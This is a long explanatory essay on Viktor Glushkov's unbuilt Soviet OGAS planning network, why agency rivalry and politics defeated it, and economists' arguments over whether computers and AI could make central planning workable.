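# Glushkov's OGAS and the question of whether AI could plan an economy

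## The Soviet planning problem and Glushkov's network

OGAS, the All-State Automated System, was a Soviet project for a national computer network that would gather economic data and help the state plan and manage production. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed it in 1962 and pursued it until his death in 1982. The Soviet Union never built it as he designed it. Advances in artificial intelligence have reopened an older dispute over whether a central authority can run a modern economy without markets, and OGAS now comes up in that dispute.

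### How a Soviet plan was made

The Soviet state owned nearly all factories, mines and land, and its officials told each enterprise what to produce and where its materials would come from. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the national plan. Each year its staff turned the priorities of the Communist Party leadership into provisional targets for the main goods, such as steel and tractors. The industrial ministries divided these targets among their enterprises, though regional economic councils did much of this work between 1957 and 1965. The enterprises then requested the coal, metal and parts they would need, and the ministries added up the requests and sent the totals to Gosplan.

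For each important good, Gosplan's planners then made a material balance. It listed every source of the good on one side (new output, imports, stocks) and every use on the other (other industries, investment, exports, shops, reserves). If the planned uses of steel exceeded the supply, planners could order the mills to make more or cut what the users received. Either choice upset other balances. Making more steel took more coal, ore and electricity, while giving the tractor plants less steel meant fewer tractors for the farms. Planners seldom had time to follow these effects beyond a round or two, and they often closed the remaining gaps by cutting back on consumer goods.

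Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) puts the number of identifiable goods in the Soviet economy at 12 million. No office could balance that many accounts, so Gosplan's staff combined goods into broad groups and left the ministries and plants to decide grades and sizes.

All of this was done on paper. *Cybernetics Behind the Curtain* (MetaFilter, 2015), quoting an article from the magazine *Nautilus*, gives roughly 4 billion documents a year for the early 1970s. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) reports that 3 million officials were trying to track the economy by 1960, and that within 20 years planning was on course to need a bureaucracy as large as the whole working population. Reynolds's article retells Benjamin Peters's history of the project, *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), so both figures probably come from there. The forecast seems to originate with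 Glushkov, who estimated in 1962 that with paper methods the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980. Forty times 3 million is 120 million, close to the entire Soviet labour force of the time, so the two versions of the forecast agree. However, the forecast was an extrapolation, and Glushkov was also proposing the remedy.

Glushkov saw the growing planning offices as a data-processing problem that computers could solve. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market publisher in the United States, argues, however, that a market ranks competing uses of resources without anyone's direction, so a state that abolishes the market has to employ people to do the ranking. If that is right, computers would speed up the clerks' work but not remove the need for it.

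### The arithmetic of a plan that adds up

An economy with only two goods is enough to show what the planners were up against. An input-output table lists how much of each good goes into making one unit of every other:

| | To make one unit of good 1 | To make one unit of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good 1 used | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Good 2 used | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose final users want 40 units of each good. A target of 40 is too low, because production itself uses up 0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 20 units of good 1 and 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 = 20 units of good 2. The planners therefore add 20 to each target. Making the extra 20 takes another 10 of each good, making those 10 takes another 5, and so on. The total is 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + …, which comes to 80. At 80 units each, both material balances close:

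- Good 1: 16 (for making good 1) + 24 (for making good 2) + 40 (final users) = 80
- Good 2: 32 (for making good 1) + 8 (for making good 2) + 40 (final users) = 80

Planners who stop after two corrections set the targets at 70. Production then uses up 35 units of each good, which leaves final users with 35 instead of 40. A plan can therefore contain a shortage even if every producer meets its target.

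The general formula is x = Ax + d, where x is the list of total outputs, A is the input-output table and d is the list of deliveries to final users. Its solution, x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, gives all the targets at once.

With two goods, this takes a few minutes. With n goods, the table has n² entries, and the standard method of solving the equations takes about n³/3 multiplications. For 1,000 goods, that means a million entries and about 330 million multiplications. A clerk who did one every ten seconds would need more than 450 working years, and doubling the number of goods would multiply the work by eight. Most entries in real tables are zero, which shortens the job, but not enough to make it feasible by hand every year. BESM, a leading Soviet computer of the mid-1950s, averaged about 8,000 operations a second. At that speed, the same problem would take about a day,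 although BESM's memory was far too small to hold the table.

Faster calculation leaves other problems unsolved. Understanding Society (2022), a blog on social science, points out that the method takes technology as given, so planners can enter a better process in the table once it exists, but nothing in the method encourages anyone to invent one. A plan can also be internally consistent and still be bad. Someone still has to decide what final users should get, choose among rival ways of making each good, and find accurate numbers for the table.

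Two Austrian economists had argued that those tasks were the real obstacle to planning. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that when the state owns all capital goods, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no meaningful prices. Without such prices, planners cannot tell which of two workable production methods costs society less. This is called the calculation problem.

Friedrich Hayek's objection, known as the knowledge problem, is that no single mind can have all the knowledge needed to allocate resources well. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, specific to particular places and moments, and often unspoken.

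### Cybernetics and Kitov's "Red Book"

Soviet reformers who looked to computers drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. Its appeal was its generality. In his 1961 article *Кибернетика и управление народным хозяйством* ("Cybernetics and the Management of the National Economy"), Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer and one of the first Soviet champions of cybernetics, defined control as obtaining, passing on and using information. By that definition, an air-defence battery and a planning office do the same kind of work, and a computer that helps one might help the other. A 2016 review of Peters's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine describes the resulting hope that linked computers would manage from Moscow an economy too complex for people to manage alone.

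Soviet ideologists at first condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Kitov read Wiener in 1952, decided that they were wrong, and drafted an article defending it. The article went through three years of seminars and revisions before the country's main philosophy journal printed it in August 1955. According to Kuteinikov's Moscow dissertation on OGAS, *Проект общегосударственной автоматизированной системы управления советской экономикой (ОГАС) и проблемы его реализации* (2011), which is based on declassified archives, the leadership came to accept cybernetics for practical reasons. The Cold War put pressure on the economy to grow faster, and computers had already proved effective in missile and air defence. The Party programme of 1961 made automated management one of the main means of building communism. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* recounts that scientists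 published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* that October, in time for the congress that adopted the programme. The collection included Kitov's article on the economy.

By then Kitov had already suffered for his ideas. He had run the Defence Ministry's computing centre since 1954, and in January 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, urging the country to build more computers and use them in the economy. In response, a commission drafted a resolution along these lines, and the leadership approved it. That autumn he sent a bolder report, known as the "Red Book". The armed forces had the country's most powerful computing centres and the staff to keep them running, so Kitov proposed linking these centres in one network to serve both the military and the civilian economy. He also sharply criticised the Defence Ministry for neglecting computers.

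The ministry's own commission, under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky, rejected the report. The military did not want to share its systems with civilian planners, and officials feared that the reorganisation would cost them power. The Party expelled Kitov and he lost his post. Glushkov knew this history when he took up the idea.

### Glushkov's design

Glushkov's plan began in November 1962, when Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, took him to see Aleksei Kosygin, then a first deputy prime minister. Kosygin liked what he heard and told him to prepare a project. A decree of 21 May 1963 started the official design work, and Pivovarov (2023) dates Glushkov's working group to 21 February 1964. In between, Glushkov sat in Gosplan's offices watching how decisions were made, spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic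 statistics, and visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms. Some popular accounts, including Reynolds's, date his plan to the late 1950s, but that was when Kitov made his proposals.

Other economists, more modestly, wanted the state to open large computing centres in the main cities, where officials would bring their problems. Glushkov thought this was already out of date. His institute had received measurements by radio from buoys in the Atlantic and fed them straight into a computer in Kyiv, as he described in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which his daughter recorded in January 1982. He wanted a network that people could use from a distance.

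The first draft bore the name of the physical network, EGSVTs, the Unified State Network of Computing Centres. The name OGAS, for the whole system of data, planning and management that would run on the network, came into use only in the early 1970s. The draft of 1964 had three tiers:

1. At the bottom, up to 20,000 local centres and terminals would stand in large enterprises, in ministries, and in shared offices for smaller enterprises. Staff there would enter the accounting, financial and statistical figures that clerks had until then put on forms.
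2. In the middle, 100 to 200 regional centres in the big industrial cities would receive these figures, process them and send them on.
3. At the top, one centre in Moscow would run the network and serve the government. Planners there would use the incoming data to work out the best plan for the whole economy, and the resulting targets and supply orders would go back down to the enterprises.

The network's regional tier was meant to reconnect the regions after Khrushchev's reform of 1957. Kuteinikov notes that the reform, by replacing most central ministries with regional councils, had broken the supply links between factories in different regions.

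Suppose that in the two-good economy, the plants that make good 1 report that each unit now takes 0.5 of good 2, up from 0.4. With final deliveries unchanged, both targets rise from 80, to about 84 for good 1 and 91 for good 2. Under paper planning, that correction might wait for the next annual plan. With the network, planners in Moscow could recompute the targets and send them out during the year, if the plants reported the change truthfully.

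It is hard to say how detailed Moscow's orders would have been. Glushkov had also written a set of mathematical models for managing the economy, but the government commission that reviewed the draft removed them. He recalled that this part was burned because it was secret, and that his institute could not keep a copy.

The design broke with the pyramid of planning offices in one respect, by letting any terminal communicate with any other. An authorised user anywhere could consult the system's data banks after an automatic identity check. A planner in Riga could look up a factory's stocks in Tashkent without sending a request up through one ministry and down through another. Fast trunk lines between the regional centres would let an operator copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto a tape in Moscow.

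### Payments, cost and staff

Glushkov also wanted the network to replace cash with electronic transfers, as a step towards the moneyless economy that Marxist theory promised under communism. Keldysh approved the rest of the plan but advised him to leave this out, since it would stir up controversy and the planning models could work without it. Glushkov agreed and put the idea to the Party's Central Committee in a separate letter. It came up for discussion several times, but the committee never adopted a resolution on it. The scheme would have done little about the calculation problem, because electronic payments need prices just as cash payments do, and Soviet officials set the prices.

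The preliminary budget for the network was 20 billion roubles. Glushkov told Kosygin that the programme would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined, because it involved industry, trade, planning and administration. He expected the main part to take three five-year periods. The first would cost 5 billion roubles and earn back more than that, and by the end of the third the returns would reach at least 100 billion. Kuteinikov puts the cost of the original project at only 5 billion roubles, which may cover just the first period, since it matches Glushkov's figure for those five years. Reynolds gives figures of 300,000 staff and 30 years for the complete system, twice as long as Glushkov allowed for the main part.

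The 1964 draft promised to offset the 300,000 new posts by freeing up to a million people from accounting, planning and supply work. They could retrain and move into production, but many of them worked for agencies whose agreement the project needed. Glushkov submitted the design that year and, by his own account, received no decision. When the Politburo, the Party's highest body, considered OGAS in 1970, it approved only a much reduced version.

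## Why OGAS was never built

Work on OGAS continued for more than a decade after the Politburo cut back Glushkov's plan in October 1970, which is where popular histories tend to end the story. Kuteinikov found in the archives that the developers signed the final design on 20 December 1980, that the government approved it, and that work stopped only in the second half of the 1980s. An explanation of the failure therefore has to cover some twenty years of redrafting as well as the 1970 meeting.

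### The agencies rewrite the plan, 1963–1969

The decree of 21 May 1963 led to a first design, which scientists wrote with little regard for the agencies it would affect. Their 1964 draft of the EGSVTs allowed separate agency systems only in exceptional cases. They also wanted a new state committee to run the network, which would have taken control of it away from both Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration.

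Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, fought the draft. In Glushkov's recollection, printed in Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, Starovsky argued that Lenin had initiated the agency, that it was coping well, and that the state needed no other source of figures. Kosygin accepted this. In July 1965 the Presidium of the Council of Ministers, the inner circle of the Soviet government, rejected the draft and sent it to Starovsky's agency and others for reworking. Glushkov remembered the meeting as November 1964, so either there were two meetings or he misdated it by eight months. Several later episodes rest on his memory alone.

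That autumn the leadership abolished the regional economic councils and brought back the ministries. Glushkov's group had planned the network around the regions. Several dozen ministries in Moscow now ran industry, each with factories across the country. Official papers dropped the word "unified" from the network's name.

The Central Statistical Administration's version amounted to a computing system based on its existing tabulating stations. Its staff studied the flow of documents through two remote offices, in Arkhangelsk and in Nukus in Central Asia, and calculated that computers there would have to perform 2,000 operations a second. Glushkov thought the figure ridiculous, since it was a quarter of the speed the BESM computer had reached in the 1950s. In autumn 1966 an expert commission reviewed this version on the orders of Gosplan's chairman, Nikolai Baibakov. This was probably the commission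 that, by Glushkov's account, rejected the draft because it covered statistics but not planning. Glushkov alone wanted to mark it unsatisfactory but still go on to the technical design.

Gosplan's officials then proposed putting computers into every ministry and assumed that the separate systems would eventually merge into a national one. Kuteinikov considers the drafts of these years the complete opposite of the 1964 design, because neither agency proposed automating the management of the economy.

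### The Politburo meeting of 1970

At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet leadership heard that the Americans were about to link computers in different cities through ARPANET, a network funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a secretary of the Central Committee, urging a return to his own plan and begging him not to appoint a commission. A commission was appointed anyway, with Vladimir Kirillin as chairman, Glushkov as his deputy, and the finance minister among its members. Its task was to draft a resolution on OGAS for the Politburo.

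Kuteinikov dates the Politburo's meeting to between 28 September and 8 October 1970 by comparing Glushkov's recollections with the decree that followed. The two most powerful men in the country were away. According to Glushkov, Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, was in Baku for an anniversary, and Kosygin, premier since 1964, was in Cairo for the funeral of Egypt's President Nasser. Mikhail Suslov, the Party's chief ideologist, chaired the meeting.

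Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, spoke against the plan. He described a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer turned the hens' lights and music on and off, and suggested that the country automate its poultry farms before it tried anything larger. Glushkov believed that Garbuzov had already turned Kosygin against the project by warning him that the Central Committee would use the proposed state committee to monitor his government. Suslov conceded that the Politburo might be making a mistake, but thought the change too revolutionary to attempt all at once.

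The Politburo refused to create the state committee and settled on a compromise. The state would pay for computers and separate management systems, and a new research institute would work on the design of the national system, but nobody had to link the machines yet. Glushkov told the meeting that economic trouble would force the country back to OGAS by the end of the decade.

Nearly all of this scene comes from Glushkov's memoirs, which he dictated in January 1982, more than eleven years after the event and within weeks of his death. He had lost the argument and had reason to make his opponents look foolish. The known movements of Brezhnev and Kosygin fit his story, and the decree of 8 October confirms that the leadership took up OGAS that autumn. His account of what Garbuzov told Kosygin in private is hearsay, since he does not claim to have been in the room.

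### The last design and the systems in use

The decree of 8 October put Glushkov's group back in charge of the design. In 1971 the Party congress adopted directives for the next five-year plan that called for automated systems in enterprises, industries and regions, with the national system to come later. Vladimir Kitov quotes them in *Pioneer of Information Science and Cybernetics* (2023). He writes as an admirer of Glushkov and is the son of Anatoly Kitov, who lost his career over his "Red Book".

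This time the scientists gave the agencies most of what they wanted. The 1980 design had 200 shared computing centres, but also 2,500 centres for clusters of organisations and 22,500 for individual ones, all due by 1990. In Kuteinikov's view, OGAS had changed from a management system into a computing service for the existing agencies. The network would now cost 40 billion roubles, which by his reckoning was eight times the original price, but was only twice Glushkov's own estimate of 20 billion.

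In December 1981 officials signed the outline of a programme to carry out the design. Glushkov died the next month, and Vladimir Kitov writes that the research institute immediately dropped OGAS. Kuteinikov dates the end of the project later, to Mikhail Gorbachev's perestroika reforms. The law on state enterprises of 30 June 1987 replaced compulsory plan targets with state orders and let enterprises sell whatever else they made. OGAS therefore lost its main purpose, which was to work out everyone's targets. Personal computers had also made its large shared centres look out of date, and the government had no money for a new design.

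Soviet organisations meanwhile set up 6,900 ASUs, automated management systems that each served one body, between 1966 and June 1984. More than 3,300 were in enterprises and about 3,200 in ministries and other agencies. Gosplan developed its own system for plan calculations. Construction of the network began only in the late 1970s. In December 1978 computers in Moscow, Riga, Kyiv, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data. By the end of 1985 the network had 21 of its hub centres, which served just over 2,000 enterprises and organisations.

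A declassified CIA report describes the links between Soviet management systems as mostly hierarchical. The links could transmit data, but a user could not work interactively on a distant computer. Glushkov had wanted this kind of remote access from the beginning.

### Competition between agencies

In *How Not to Network a Nation*, which draws on Moscow archives and an early draft of an article by Gerovitch, Peters (2016) blames OGAS's failure on the way Soviet institutions treated one another. In the abstract of his 2009 paper, which appears in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, he attributes the failure in part to unregulated competition and infighting over resources, within the state and among academics. His book reverses the usual Cold War contrast between capitalist competition and socialist cooperation. According to the summary in MIT Press Bookstore's *How Not to Network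 a Nation Lib/E*, he credits ARPANET to well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research.

The redrafting of the 1960s supports him. Each agency had its own budget and staff and stood to gain from its own system and lose from a shared one. Only the top leadership could have overruled them. Glushkov made the same point when he compared himself with the heads of the rocket and nuclear programmes, who, unlike him, could take their problems straight to a member of the Politburo.

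ARPANET is an awkward comparison, however, because it let universities, government agencies and defence sites exchange information, and nobody expected it to run their affairs. OGAS would have changed the work of every planning and supply office in the country, so far more people had a reason to obstruct it. No American agency tried to build anything like OGAS. Times Higher Education's review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* adds that the Soviet design was rigid and multi-tiered, almost the opposite of the flexible American one. News of ARPANET helped to bring OGAS back before the Politburo, which suggests the reviewer is wrong to think that ARPANET's launch in 1969 doomed the project.

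Peters's explanation also leaves open why the leadership did not make the ministries cooperate on OGAS, as it had when they competed over missiles and atomic bombs. Vladimir Kitov's first answer is that the leaders did not understand the technology. Malinovsky tells a story that supports this. Kirilenko asked Glushkov what use OGAS was when Glushkov was offering a two per cent gain in a plant's efficiency and a speech to the workers could achieve five. However, few of the leaders can have understood rocketry either. They could watch a rocket fly, but they had only Glushkov's forecasts of the benefits of OGAS, and he was the one asking for the money.

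Gerovitch argues that the agencies accepted computers but reshaped the network to strengthen their own control over information. His 2008 article, whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, traces how Party and government bodies debated and revised the proposals. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his conclusion that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with a tool whose uses the government itself defined.

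This accounts for the thousands of ASUs, which simple obstruction would not. It also fits a smaller episode. Glushkov's institute designed a standard factory system at a radio plant in Kuntsevo, near Moscow, and he obtained orders for 600 systems in nine ministries to follow it. By Glushkov's account, only one ministry really complied, and at least 50 of its plants received the system. Most of the others put the Kuntsevo name on their own work. The ministry that complied had started late and had little of its own to protect. Jealousy over information may explain the others' behaviour, but they may simply have been reluctant to discard systems they had already paid for.

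### Fear of exposure

According to Kuteinikov's summary, the economist Grigorii Khanin suspects that officials did not want OGAS built because scientists with access to it could have uncovered huge distortions in the official economic figures and other defects that officials were hiding from the public.

In principle, OGAS was a real danger to anyone who reported false figures. Suppose a steel mill reports that it shipped 100 tonnes while its customers report receiving 90. If the mill's figures go to one ministry and the customers' figures to another, the discrepancy can go unnoticed for years. A shared data bank would hold both numbers, and anyone with access could compare them.

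The evidence for Khanin's view is circumstantial. Starovsky's hostility is consistent with it, since his agency compiled the official statistics. But he would have had good reason to resist OGAS even if every figure had been accurate, because it would have ended his agency's control of the data. The spread of ASUs does not show whether Khanin was right, since a factory's or ministry's own computer kept its figures in-house. The lack of a confession is only weak evidence against him, because an official who feared exposure is unlikely to have written that down.

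### Machines and money

By one estimate, the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers in January 1970 and the United States had 62,500. Many of the 20,000 local sites in Glushkov's draft would have needed only a terminal, but the plan still required far more equipment than the country had.

*A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) describes the Soviet BESM-6 of 1968 as faster than all but the most powerful Western computers. But it was designed for science, and Glushkov recalled that in the mid-1960s nobody in the country was developing computers for economic data. Soviet industry began to mass-produce a copy of the IBM 360 in the early 1970s, which Kuteinikov thinks made a national network realistic. Even these machines had little memory, slow processors and poor software, and trained staff were scarce. An ASU took five to ten years to design, and many brought small returns because they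 did little to improve management.

Peters writes that the story of OGAS has far less to do with technology than with institutions and politics, in a passage quoted in Yee's (2017) review of *How Not to Network a Nation*. That may go too far for the 1960s, when Soviet industry probably could not have equipped the network on Glushkov's timetable. But a shortage of equipment does not explain why officials spread the computers they had over thousands of unconnected systems. Price was not decisive either, at least on paper, since the design that the government approved in 1980 cost at least twice as much as the one it had rejected in 1965.

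### Economists with other plans

Glushkov also competed with economists for Kosygin's support. Evsei Liberman and others wanted the state to judge enterprises by their sales and profits and to leave more decisions to managers. The reform the leadership announced in September 1965 adopted part of this programme. Glushkov recalled with some bitterness that the economists had promised Kosygin their reform would cost no more than the paper the decree was printed on.

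A third programme came from Nikolai Fedorenko, director of the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow and a former member of Glushkov's first commission. His economists called it the system of optimal functioning of the economy. Planners would compute shadow prices, each showing how much one more unit of a scarce resource would add to the plan's result. Enterprises would use these prices to choose what to produce. The state would still set the goals and need computers, but Moscow would not have to work out detailed orders for every plant. Vladimir Kitov lists the economists' lobby among the forces that defeated OGAS.

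The timing fits this rivalry well. The government rejected the 1964 design two months before it announced Kosygin's reform. It returned to OGAS in 1970, when it was winding down the reform and tightening central control, and gave OGAS up in 1987, when it freed enterprises from plan targets. But the outcome of the Politburo meeting does not fit, because the leaders by then wanted more central control and still refused Glushkov the committee he thought essential to OGAS.

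### Where the evidence runs out

Changes in economic policy largely explain when the leadership took up and dropped OGAS, but not why each new draft left the agencies with more systems of their own. The agencies' self-interest is the best available explanation for that, and Kuteinikov names it as the main obstacle to the project.

His verdict leaves open what the agencies were protecting. Peters stresses resources, Gerovitch stresses control over information, and Khanin stresses concealment. Any of these motives would lead officials to resist a shared network and welcome one of their agency's own, and the same official could have had all three. The agencies also had reason to fear the staff cuts that Glushkov's design promised.

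Kuteinikov could not obtain the records of the top-level discussions of the 1964 design, and concludes that the available sources do not reveal the leaders' motives. Papers from the Finance Ministry or the Central Statistical Administration might reveal them, if they show what Garbuzov and Starovsky told their staff about the network. Vladimir Kitov does not rule out interference by American intelligence, but he offers no evidence for it.

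## The case that computers and AI make central planning workable

The failure of OGAS does not settle whether a computed plan could have run the Soviet economy. People who think such a plan could work today make two claims. The older claim is that computers can do the calculations for a national plan, including working out the prices that Mises thought only a market could supply. The newer claim is that AI can give planners the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central office could have.

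### Lange's prices without a market

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, published the best-known answer to Mises in 1936. As Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) summarises the strategy, socialists accepted the economists' account of supply and demand, but argued that a state could do the market's calculations and then aim for a better social outcome. In Lange's scheme, people choose their jobs and buy consumer goods in ordinary markets. The state owns the factories, and a planning board sets the prices of steel, machines and other producer goods. Managers must use the cheapest combination of inputs at the board's prices and expand output until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.

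The first prices can be guesses. If steel costs 100 roubles a tonne and users order more than the mills offer, the board raises the price. The mills then make more, and some users switch to other materials. If steel piles up unsold, the board lowers the price. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a hostile blog post, traces the idea to the economist Léon Walras, who imagined an auctioneer calling out prices until every market cleared. Lange's board would only have to notice shortages and surpluses, as traders do, without solving any equations.

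Thirty years later, Lange thought a computer could solve the equations after all. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, he called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, a phrase that Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes. He expected some problems to remain too large or too expensive for any computer, and would have left those to the market. This is more cautious than the view that an article for the IMF (2025) attributes to him, that computers would in effect replace the market. He saw the computer's special advantage in long-term investment, where current prices are a poor guide.

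### Kantorovich's shadow prices

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, found a way to compute prices from the plan itself. In the late 1930s a plywood trust asked him how to divide its logs among its machines. His solution became the basis of linear programming, the mathematics of getting the most out of limited resources.

Suppose a planner has 90 tonnes of steel and 90 units of electricity. A plough takes 2 tonnes of steel and 1 unit of electricity, a pump takes 1 tonne and 2 units, and the planner values each at 1 point. The best plan is 30 ploughs and 30 pumps, for 60 points. With one more tonne of steel, the planner could rearrange production and score 60⅓. The shadow price of steel is therefore a third of a point per tonne, and the same reasoning gives a third of a point per unit for electricity.

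Now two engineers propose new ways of making a pump, which is worth 1 point. The first method uses 1.5 tonnes of steel and 1.2 units of electricity, which cost 0.9 points at the shadow prices, so the planner should adopt it. The second uses 2 tonnes and 1.2 units, which cost about 1.07 points, so the planner should reject it. Mises had argued that nobody could make this comparison without a market for steel and electricity.

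But the answer depends on the scores. If the leadership decides that a pump is worth 1.5 points, the shadow price of steel falls to a sixth of a point and the shadow price of electricity rises to two thirds. The inputs for the method the planner turned down are now worth about 1.13 points, less than the pump, so the method becomes worth using. Shadow prices solve the calculation problem only for a planner who already knows what each final good is worth and has accurate figures for every production method. Fedorenko's programme, a rival to OGAS, relied on such prices.

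Electricity markets already use something similar. Streetwise Professor describes how, in parts of the United States, a regional operator collects offers to supply power and bids to buy it, for each location and for intervals as short as five minutes. An optimisation program then decides which plants should run. The post compares this to Lange's planning. But the figures come from companies bidding with their own money, so the example shows that central computation can work on market data, but not that planners could do without the bidders.

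### How much computing a national plan needs

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, made the modern case for computed planning in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). In their system, the state sells consumer goods at prices that balance demand with the available supply. If a good sells for more than the labour that went into it, directly and through its inputs, planners make more of it, and if it sells for less, they make less. Consumers so decide what the economy should deliver, and the computers only have to calculate the inputs needed to produce it.

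Cockshott and Cottrell's main technical point is that most entries in an input-output table are zero. A loaf of bread takes flour, yeast and an oven, but no ball bearings directly. Planners can skip the zeros and repeat the round-by-round correction from the two-good example, in which each round halved the remaining gap. At that rate, twenty rounds would leave less than a millionth of the original gap.

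If there are 12 million goods, the Soviet figure, and each takes 100 direct inputs, one round needs 1.2 billion multiplications and twenty rounds need 24 billion. The standard method, which doesn't skip the zeros, would need nearly 600 billion billion. A computer doing a trillion multiplications a second would take about 18 years using the standard method. It would do the twenty rounds in a fraction of a second, plus the time to fetch the figures from memory.

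In a 2012 essay, "In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You", the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that finding the best plan is much harder than finding one whose inputs and outputs balance. Finding the best plan means choosing among all the ways of making each good, as Kantorovich's method does. With the general-purpose algorithms Shalizi considered, computing time grows roughly with the number of variables to the power of 3.5. He generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem with 12,000 variables in one second. A problem with 12 million would then take about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years. The real problem is even larger, because bread in Minsk today and bread in Omsk next week are different goods to a planner. Factories whose unit costs fall as they grow also break the method's assumption that costs rise in proportion to output.

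Cockshott and Cottrell argue that planners do not need the best plan. Their book, which appeared long before Shalizi's essay, describes a procedure that starts from a rough plan and repeatedly moves resources from goods that are over target to goods that are under it. The procedure stops when further changes barely improve the plan, and the computation required grows only a little faster than the number of goods. Neither this procedure nor a real market is guaranteed to produce the best possible result.

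The reply succeeds against the thousand-year estimate, which applies to exact solutions found by general methods. But a rough plan yields only rough shadow prices, so a planner choosing between two production methods with similar costs could easily pick the wrong one. Even so, computing speed is no longer the main obstacle to a national plan. The planners would lack the 1.2 billion accurate entries in the table and a way to keep them up to date.

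Writers on AI and planning disagree about whether data processing was the main obstacle to central planning. The abstract of *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, attributes the failure of twentieth-century planning mainly to people's inability to manage the necessary data, analysis and control. The IMF article follows Hayek in holding that processing the data was never the main difficulty. It argues that Soviet planners could run standardised operations but struggled when technology was changing, because they had no benchmarks for judging how well a factory was doing.

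### When local knowledge can be transferred

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to Hayek's argument about the knowledge problem if AI can do all the mental work that people do.

They model a firm but apply its lessons to whole economies. A café chain has a headquarters and two branches, each with a local manager. Headquarters and the managers first settle who owns the shops. Everyone then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to what each contributes to every group that could form, with headquarters or alone. A manager who owns her shop could run it by herself if negotiations failed, which gets her a larger share of what her effort earns, so she puts in more effort.

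The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the return to effort rises when headquarters directs both shops together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the return, from 0 to 1, that a manager could still get on her own.

In Hayek's case, a manager cannot pass her knowledge on to anyone else. Headquarters can buy the ovens, but in the model a shop earns nothing without its manager's knowledge. Owning one manager's shop therefore doesn't help headquarters when it bargains with the other. Central ownership takes away the managers' fallback without giving headquarters a stronger reason to invest, so the chain does better when the managers own their shops.

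Suppose AI can now record what the managers know, from sales data, transcripts and sensors. Headquarters can then own each shop together with the knowledge needed to run it. Let v be the return to a manager's extra effort when she works with headquarters and only her own shop is involved. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her incentive to make that effort is:

- λv/6 if headquarters owns both shops
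- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns her own

The fractions come from the rule for dividing the proceeds. Central ownership gives the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could get 20 per cent of the return alone (α = 0.2), λ must exceed 1.6, meaning that coordination must raise the return to effort by more than 60 per cent. If she could get half, λ must exceed 2.5. Meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better, but it can also be better at a lower λ because headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns the shops.

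Knowledge that headquarters can collect is still useless if nobody there has time to consider it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N local units, of which headquarters can process only K. With managers who are all alike, central ownership does better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 units and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle only 10 units, because coordination helps 10 managers while all 100 lose their fallback. The threshold falls to about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 units, and to about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. This condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary. The formula also assumes that the gain from coordination is the same however many units headquarters combines, which the economists admit is a strong assumption.

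The model shows clearly why better AI would favour the centre, but not how far the shift would go, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any industry. Their result weakens Hayek's objection but not Mises's, since they take the value of output as given and do not explain how a planner would value coffee and ovens if nobody traded them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several other limits. AI may handle rare situations badly, because it has little data on them, and may misjudge unusual tastes. Machines spread over long distances may have to decide locally because signals take time to travel. Laws may require human decisions, and people may want them anyway. Local managers may also do better in periods of turbulence or innovation. They expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves. This worries them because concentrated economic power can become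 concentrated political power.

### Retail chains and the "People's Republic of Walmart"

Supporters' best evidence comes from retail chains. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies began using a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that generated each store's restocking orders automatically. Walmart's central managers decided what each store would carry.

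Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give figures for the whole retail sector. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence than the two company histories, because a chain can own thousands of shops and still let their managers decide what to sell. Cheap finance and permissive merger rules could also have helped the chains grow.

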